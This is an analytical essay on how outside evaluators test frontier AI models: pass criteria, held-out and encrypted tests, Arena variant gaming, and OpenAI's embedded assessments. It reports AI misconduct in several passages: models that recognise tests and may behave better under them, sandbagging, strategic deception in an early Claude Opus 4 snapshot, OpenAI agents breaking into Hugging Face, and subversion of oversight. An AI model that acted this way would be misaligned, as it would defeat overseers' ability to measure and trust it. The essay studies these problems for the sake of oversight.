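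Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements without help. It argued that if Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had broken the old rules, but said that people had relied on those promises and that breaking them made future cooperation harder. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks that the specific commitments were a mistake in the first place. In a second post, thezvi pointed out that since Anthropic can change the policy at any time, the whole arrangement rests on trust.

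A company can have good reasons to abandon a promise, but outsiders can still reasonably trust its next one less. Under the current rules, Anthropic's chief executive and its safety policy officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. That is good disclosure, but nobody outside the company has to agree to the change or gets advance notice of it.

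Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how a company can make changes to its safety goals easy to follow. The page keeps former goals in their original wording, with the dates on which Anthropic set, completed and removed them. Anthropic also lists changes to its thresholds in its August 2026 risk report.

OpenAI has revised its thresholds too. The first version of its Preparedness Framework graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed the release only of models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. The second version, from April 2025, keeps only the High and Critical thresholds and allows the release of a High model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI said it wanted clearer levels tied to specific actions. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying other policies would cover it, and allowed itself to relax its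 requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies' policies now depend partly on what their competitors do.

The fixed baseline in OpenAI's policy makes its threshold harder to move. As METR quotes the policy, a model reaches the High level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the latest rival, every new model might seem to add only a little, however dangerous the series had become.

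### A threshold met by expectation

One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the company to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. In Anthropic's example, if normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power per year, doubled progress means two years' worth in one, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

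Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold in the period up to 15 July, a week after the latest rewording took effect, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

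Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and it updated its position in filings for investors. On 2 November it wrote that it might be about to meet the threshold, as reported in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). On 9 November it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it wrote in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The filing is compatible with the system card because it is about the direction of the company's research, not a single model.

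There is a good case for including expectations, because measurements of progress arrive late and a company that waits for proof may act too late. Zinner notes that Anthropic admitted in the same filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. In this case, the word "expect" also led Anthropic to declare the threshold met earlier than it would have based on its observations alone.

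But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a measurement. METR could work out the factor of 1.97 because it had the data. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment, and does not specify in the filing which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. A less cautious company with the same evidence could say that it did not expect a doubling yet. To make this kind of threshold checkable, a developer could fix its forecasting method in advance and deposit each forecast with a third party. An evaluator could then apply the method and later compare the forecasts with what happened.

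### Fixed tests and surprises

The main objection to fixing criteria in advance is that they go out of date. Anthropic has found this with biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so those tests no longer show that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. Laboratory studies could give a better answer, but more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. A fixed test can also miss a danger that nobody had thought of.

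Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a similar complaint about the COMPare project, writing that pre-specified outcomes can turn out to be poor choices or wrong, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT allows changes if researchers declare and explain them. They followed the same rule in their own study, adding two measures at the end and stating that these were not in the original plan.

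AI evaluators can go further and split an evaluation into a fixed part and an open-ended part. In the fixed part, the evaluator applies the locked criterion and reaches a verdict. In the open-ended part, the evaluator spends an agreed number of days looking for anything worrying, using whatever methods seem promising, and reports the findings under a separate heading. These findings cannot turn a fail into a pass. If the agent passes but the evaluator discovers that the agent hides its mistakes from users, the evaluator reports both side by side and can add that behaviour to the criterion for the next engagement.

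Medical trials work in much the same way. Researchers can still report benefits they did not plan to measure, as 12 of Kaplan and Irvin's later trials did, but these findings are a reason to run another trial and don't decide whether the original one succeeded.

To keep a fixed criterion from becoming outdated, the parties can give it an expiry date, such as six months after registration. When they replace it, they can run the old and new tests once on the same model. If the model passes the new test but fails the old one, readers can see that the standard has changed and ask why. Running both tests costs more, and could cost much more for long agent tasks.

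Ambiguous results are a weaker reason for giving up fixed criteria, because a decision rule can settle in advance how to treat them. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards. It could have written down a rule that a model counts as above the threshold unless the evidence shows it is below. Such a rule would prevent the developer from deciding after the test that an unclear result was good enough, but it would not resolve the scientific uncertainty or persuade other companies to act, which was a large part of Anthropic's complaint.

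In the open-ended part, the evaluator chooses where to look and how serious to call its findings, which brings back the discretion that the fixed criterion was meant to remove. Separating this part from the one with the fixed criterion at least lets readers see which conclusions depend on the evaluator's judgement.

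## Keeping the test secret and checking which model was tested

Once the specimen clause is on a public register, the developer of the office agent knows which four kinds of action count against the agent and will train it to avoid them. Some of this training is welcome, because an agent that learns never to send data outside its network is safer for clients whatever task they give it. But a developer that gets hold of the 1,000 test tasks can train the agent to behave well on those tasks without making it any more careful on others.

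The parties therefore need to publish the rules of the test but keep its tasks secret. They can publish the claim, the prohibited actions, the types of task and their proportions, the scoring rule, the threshold and a few dozen sample tasks. The evaluator keeps the task pool private and records the pool's hash on the register, which later shows that nobody swapped in easier tasks. The published samples also let critics object if the tasks don't resemble real office work.

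### Held-out sets and fresh items

A held-out test set contains items the developer has not seen. Without one, test questions can get into a model's training data by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of text from the web and from users. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study as strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into about half of 31 models. It also cites a 2026 study in which contamination raised scores more in larger models.

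Withholding the tasks from the developer works well until the first test. Most frontier models run on the developer's own servers, so the developer can read every task the evaluator sends. It can promise not to keep the tasks or train on them, but the evaluator usually can't check. In the specimen clause, the developer has not seen the 1,000 tasks before the test, but it could have a copy of all of them afterwards, so a second attempt needs 1,000 new ones.

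DualChem is a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI, built it with a US government AI centre and withholds the questions so that models cannot learn them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But Scale has tested about 30 frontier models on it, and if it did so through their usual interfaces, the developers' servers have received the questions.

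The evaluator can write fresh items for each round instead. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, keeps reserve prompts so it can replace the ones it has used. Fresh items also help detect leaks. If an agent takes prohibited actions in 0.2% of old tasks and 1.5% of comparable new ones, it has probably learned the old tasks. However, new items may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the evaluator should run an earlier model on both sets before comparing results. Writing new items is also expensive, particularly for agent tasks that take hours and need a working simulated office.

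### FrontierMath

Secrecy fails if the developer pays for the test and receives a copy. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about.

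In January 2025, after public criticism, Epoch's associate director Tamay Besiroglu said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch then clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50.

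Epoch now publishes who funded the problems and who can see them, and it promised to tell future contributors about both. When it added a harder tier of 50 problems in 2025, it kept 20 of them as a holdout.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better harness or a different set of problems, and the released model was also a different version. Still, a developer that can run the real questions privately can choose the checkpoint, prompt and settings that score best, and an agreement not to train on the questions does not forbid this.

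### The encrypted test of Gemini

An evaluator could avoid sending its questions to the developer by running the model on its own computers. It would need the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

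In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners tried a way around this problem. The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, on prompts from AILuminate's reserve that no model had processed before. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, written for Google DeepMind by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), describes the aim as keeping the model's weights hidden from the evaluator and the prompts hidden from Google.

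The test ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that the owner of the machine cannot read. The chip also signs a hash of the software that is running, so that someone far away can check it before sending any data. This check is called attestation. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure, which uses PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined:

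1. One party starts the enclave, which in this case ran on Google's own cloud. That party can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
2. Both parties ask for the signed hash and compare it with the one they expect.
3. Each party uploads its code and may black out passages that contain trade secrets. A program checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
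4. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
5. The model's weights and the encrypted prompts enter the enclave over encrypted connections.
6. The model answers the prompts, and the enclave releases the results to whichever party the two sides chose in advance.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, and its staff decrypted and graded the responses. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model separately with its own secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

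Google and its partners published the method but no safety score for Gemini, so readers can judge how well the test protected both sides' secrets but not how safe the model was. According to AVERI's own account, written by Carly Tryens and reported in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. A detailed private report can reveal something about the prompts, since a developer that learns where its model failed can guess what the evaluator asked.

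Trask and colleagues report that the pilot fell short of its design in several ways. Google could not run the model entirely on open-source code without a great deal of extra engineering, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and check that they got the same hash. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

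This last point is the most serious for evaluator independence. An enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Usually the cloud provider has little reason to care about the result, but here the provider, Google, was also the developer under test. A future test could use another company's cloud and have someone else verify the attestation. Google also had a large part in the public account, since half of the technical report's 30 authors list it as an affiliation. OpenMined names Google among its early funders, while AVERI took no payment for the work.

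Scale is another problem, because the pilot's model fitted on one graphics chip, while the largest models need many machines working together. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing required, according to a figure that Trask and colleagues take from the chip maker Nvidia. Legal work and code review took up much more of the effort. Still, the pilot went well beyond OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British government's institute, which used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of public test data.

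The same method could protect a pass criterion. If the approved code included the scoring rule and the threshold, the enclave could release a verdict that neither party could edit. This would suit tests that software can grade, but AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves. Testing an office agent would also require a simulated network inside the enclave.

### NIST's tests on blind data

NIST, the US standards institute, has agreed to research similar methods with OpenMined. NIST's own testing programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026 and is simpler. Outside experts give NIST unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST tests them as a neutral third party.

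NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests in which models answer questions about images. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that trap single electrons. The others cover variants in the human genome (10,000 trials) and public safety events (3,000 trials). Each test has a published plan and a fixed measure of error, so developers know how NIST will score their models without knowing the test items.

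NIST posts results for every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it. A developer therefore can't withhold a bad result after entering, though it can decide not to enter. In its launch road map, NIST (2026) reported results from just one model and planned to accept very few more in the first phase.

AITE is a measurement programme without pass marks, and none of its first tests covers the dangers that frontier evaluators look for. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data or to treat a result as an endorsement.

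### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a popular leaderboard, run by LMArena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. The questions are always new, which makes them hard to memorise, but a developer could enter many private variants of a model and publish the result for only one.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 model variants and Google ten between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 when the vision leaderboard was included. Meta ran these tests just before releasing its Llama 4 models.

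Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could help. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The study's simulations are less convincing because a summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

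LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gains depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the advantage would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error.

That is true, but a developer that selects its best variant benefits from this kind of error. With a margin of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical variants would on average score about 20 points too high. LMArena's smaller figure is also plausible, since more votes reduce the margin. A lucky score fades only if voting continues after the release, and by then the developer may already have received press coverage for it.

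The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could do the same if there was capacity, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. It adds that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer and blogger Willison objected that this missed the main point, which was that companies could still pick the best of dozens of variants and leave the other scores unpublished.

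Another dispute concerns the votes and questions that developers collect while their models are on the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In an experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. Even so, new questions from the same users resemble the old ones, and a developer can train for the users' tastes without seeing the new questions in advance.

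LMArena agreed to state that every developer may test several variants. If a company has tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena will mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive after the release. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to go further by setting a public limit on the number of variants and publishing every score. Publishing every score matters most for a pass criterion, because a reader who knows about all 27 attempts can allow for them.

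### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The announcement, which Willison reproduces, advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. Meta had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters, and its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported from more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena released.

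LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that it would update its rules. It then scored the public version, which ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News. Meta had a partial defence, since LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted. But few readers would have gathered from this that the score belonged to a different model from the one they were downloading.

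### Tying a result to a version

A contract can prevent this by making the pass apply only to the exact system tested. The specimen clause already identifies that system by its digital fingerprint and settings, so the developer only has to agree not to cite the result for anything else. US government certificates for encryption products work this way. Each lists the versions a laboratory tested, and a version not on the list does not count as validated.

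Small differences between versions can matter. Apollo Research studied checkpoints from one training run of an OpenAI o3 model without safety training, after giving them some further training on synthetic documents. MINT Research reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. A pass for the earlier checkpoint would therefore be weak evidence about how the later one behaves.

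The contract also has to specify which changes require a new test. An illustrative clause for the office agent might contain these rules:

| Change after the test | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Any further training of the weights | Repeat the full test on fresh tasks |
| New system prompt, tools, reasoning effort or safeguards | Repeat the full test, unless the evaluator agrees in writing that the change cannot make prohibited actions more likely |
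| New host or lower numerical precision | Let the evaluator compare the new system's answers with the old one's, and repeat the full test if they differ |
| No change for six months | Repeat the full test, because the old result expires |

Developers will complain that they update their products every few weeks and can't repeat a 1,000-trial test each time. The FDA has dealt with a similar complaint from makers of AI medical devices. It lets them describe in advance the changes they plan and the tests each change must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. An AI developer and an evaluator could agree on a similar plan, although it is harder to predict what further training will do to a general-purpose agent than to a device that reads scans.

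The evaluator's own changes can also make a result out of date. When METR expanded its task suite and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models, which OpenAI cites as good practice.

If a model's weights are public, anyone can compute their hash to check that customers get the tested version. With a hosted model, outsiders see only its answers. They can send the same prompts many times to the tested system and the public one and check whether the answers follow the same statistical pattern. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) to check companies that hosted Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 of 31 services gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's original weights. The method can reveal a swap but not the reason for it, and it may miss a change that affects only rare behaviour. Attestation could provide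 stronger proof if the developer also served its customers from enclaves that reported the hash of the weights.

The evaluator should also buy some access through ordinary customer accounts, because a developer that recognises the evaluator's account can send that account's requests to a more careful version of the model, even if the contract describes the normal one.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

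Volkswagen sold customers the same diesel cars that passed the US emissions test, which had an exact, public limit, but the cars' software detected when they were being tested. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car drives a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. The software checked signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015. Volkswagen had sold about half a million of these cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide.

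Volkswagen's cars would have kept passing laboratory tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted the truth only after regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval procedure.

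### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception into the software. An AI model, however, may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because its training data includes text about AI evaluations and because many test scenarios look artificial. Its developer may be as unaware of this as the evaluator.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, meaning deliberately do worse than it could. Apollo gave the model reason to believe that high scores might lead the developer to erase some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored between 99.6% and 100%. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it was aware of an alignment evaluation.

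If GPT-5.5 did well partly because it suspected a test, the good result is weaker evidence about what it does elsewhere. The 52% figure does not show that this happened, because the model could have answered just as honestly without that suspicion.

The effect on a behavioural pass mark can be large. As an invented example, suppose the office agent recognises the test in 90% of trials and then behaves perfectly, but otherwise takes a prohibited action in 4% of tasks. Its average rate of prohibited actions in the test is 0.4%, so it passes the specimen clause about 63% of the time. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, its rate is 4%, four times the 1% limit.

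The parties could declare the test void if the model shows signs of knowing it is being tested in too many trials. In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, any limit below 52% would have voided the sandbagging result. Such a rule would give the developer a reason to train the model not to mention its suspicions, which would remove the evidence but perhaps not the awareness. A better rule is to publish the share of trials with such signs and the rate of prohibited actions with and without them. If the model behaves much worse when it shows no suspicion, readers should distrust the overall rate. Similar rates are only mildly reassuring, because the model may have noticed the test without mentioning it.

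Tests for dangerous abilities have a related weakness, since a model that recognises the test could hide what it can do. In UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform, and another tried ten methods of finding them but could not reliably tell them from the honest ones. Training a model briefly on correct answers brought out hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

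Evaluators can make a test harder for a model to recognize by building tasks from real customer requests, with the customers' permission, and by removing giveaways such as invented company names and convenient passwords. Tests can only be so realistic, because an evaluator cannot let an agent leak real data to see whether it would.

The AI equivalent of the road test of Volkswagen's cars is to measure what the agent does after release. The parties could agree that a pass is provisional until reviewers have checked a random sample of, say, 10,000 real tasks for the same four kinds of prohibited action, and that it lapses if more than 1% of the tasks include one. This would catch an agent that behaves well only in tests, as long as it doesn't also hide its actions from the reviewers. The check would come too late to prevent a harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens. The records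 of those tasks belong to the developer and its customers, so the evaluator needs to secure the right to see them before it agrees to the test.

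## What access, scope and time the developer grants

An evaluator has to negotiate the right to read records of real tasks. The developer also decides which models the evaluator can use, which documents and staff it can consult, and how long it has. If the evaluator of the office agent gets only an ordinary customer account, it cannot test a criterion about how the agent behaves inside the developer's own offices, however carefully the parties wrote that criterion.

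### What each kind of access can support

| Access | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats customers and resists attackers | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Model without safeguards | Whether the model has a dangerous ability | How well the safeguards work |
| Reasoning traces | Whether a score reflects cheating, refusal or suspicion of a test | Anything the model does not write down |
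| Checkpoints | Whether a behaviour grew or faded during training | Why it did |
| Training data and rewards | Whether training rewarded a behaviour, or included the test questions | Whether the model learned the behaviour |
| Internal records | What models did inside the company and how staff responded | Events that nobody logged |
| Staff | How the company works in practice, and where to look next | What staff do not know or may not discuss |

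Safeguards usually come in layers, so a tester who has only the public product must get past the first layer before testing the second. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models with some protections removed, as well as internal policy documents. The institute tested safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

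Reasoning traces help explain a score. An evaluator who saw only GPT-5.5's answers in the sandbagging test would have had no reason to doubt its near-perfect score.

Testing a single checkpoint supports claims only about that checkpoint. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the models Apollo has tested for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. In May 2025, Apollo found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. That result doesn't show whether the released version was as deceptive. Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints, and such a comparison can show whether a problem is growing.

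Even a thorough test of the finished model comes too late to check some claims. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this incident happened much earlier in development than the final checkpoint. It adds that many risks depend on the company's controls as well as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo wants to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a test run shortly before release can't prevent a break-in during development.

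Internal records can also change conclusions that outsiders have drawn without them. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace, but data on unreleased models made that argument untenable.

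### How long the evaluator gets

Outside testers often have only days before a release (SecureBio had four days with Astra), and investigations inside a company can be just as rushed. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit got two days on site at OpenAI and then two further visits, six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. Newer arrangements are longer, with six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. METR spent several months on its study of Anthropic.

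Under the specimen clause, a short testing period would make a good agent more likely to fail. The clause requires 1,000 trials of up to four hours each. If every trial takes four hours and the evaluator can run 20 at once, the trials alone take 200 hours, or just over eight days without a break. In four days the evaluator could finish 480. To keep the risk of a false pass below 5%, it could then allow only one prohibited trial, and a good agent with a true rate of 0.2% would pass about 75% of the time instead of 95%.

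The short period hurts the developer in this case, because the decision rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. Most outside reports instead state whether the evaluator found evidence of danger. A short test then helps the developer, since an evaluator with four days will usually find less than one with forty. A developer that has to prove its case has a reason to offer more time, and that incentive is probably more reliable than goodwill.

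### OpenAI's four agreements

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let staff from four organisations work inside the company as embedded assessors. The four are Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the main terms.

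| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Access | Speaking to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Not specified | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not specified |
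| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Not specified | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not specified |

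Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, so it has real independence there. But it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, because its findings are mainly for the people who train the models.

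Apollo has the most ambitious task. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

All four are broad, so partial access weakens them quickly. If Apollo sees the rewards from only one stage of training, it can at most conclude that this stage did not encourage subversion, because the model might have learned it at another stage.

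Testing the third claim requires records of internal use, and the result depends on who selects them. Suppose OpenAI's staff ran ten million agent sessions in a year (an invented figure), and Apollo reads 30,000 of them, chosen at random, without finding an attempt. By the rule of three (three divided by the number of trials), the rate is then probably below 1 in 10,000, so there could still have been up to 1,000 attempts. If OpenAI picks the 30,000 sessions, that limit doesn't hold, because they may contain fewer attempts than usual. Sampling can't establish that a criterion of "no attempts" has been met, but with random access Apollo could test a criterion of "fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions".

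OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. The promise is useful, but Apollo would struggle to tell when OpenAI had broken it, since almost any internal record involves intellectual property.

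OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who work on site and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a well-informed critic. The contract should therefore require OpenAI to give written reasons for a rejection.

### Altman's pledge

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already pledged employee-level access for embedded evaluators, and it brought in Accenture. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge in its November announcement, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It presented the agreements as a step towards its commitments under the White House document.

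Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

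thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic's changes to its policy, called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the agreements reasonable as a first step. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much of what the assessors examine.

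OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Much of this is true. The assessors will see things that outsiders rarely see, and letting them read every message would expose trade secrets and private conversations that have nothing to do with safety. But Altman made the pledge without those exceptions, and the November terms fall well short of any ordinary meaning of "employee-like". The term was also a poor criterion, because employees differ greatly in what they can see. METR had been more specific in October, when it wrote that evaluators should ideally have access to code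 and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. A pledge that listed the systems, records and kinds of staff would have been easier to check and harder to narrow later.

### The December dispute with Apollo

The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). That part was reinforcement learning.

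Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). He said that the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what looked like an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell what the limits on access are.

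The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI may be sharing an enormous amount of data about one run while Apollo still lacks what it needs to make claims about training as a whole and about internal use. Nightingale's researchers called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

The parties announced the four claims before they had settled which models, stages and records the claims covered. For the office agent, the developer and evaluator could avoid this by listing the evidence each claim requires and signing the claims and the list together. If the developer refuses to provide an item, the evaluator can narrow the claim before work starts. Under this arrangement, OpenAI would have had to accept "this training run did not encourage subversion" as the headline or provide more evidence.

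### The dismissed researchers

Staff also need to feel safe speaking to an evaluator. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

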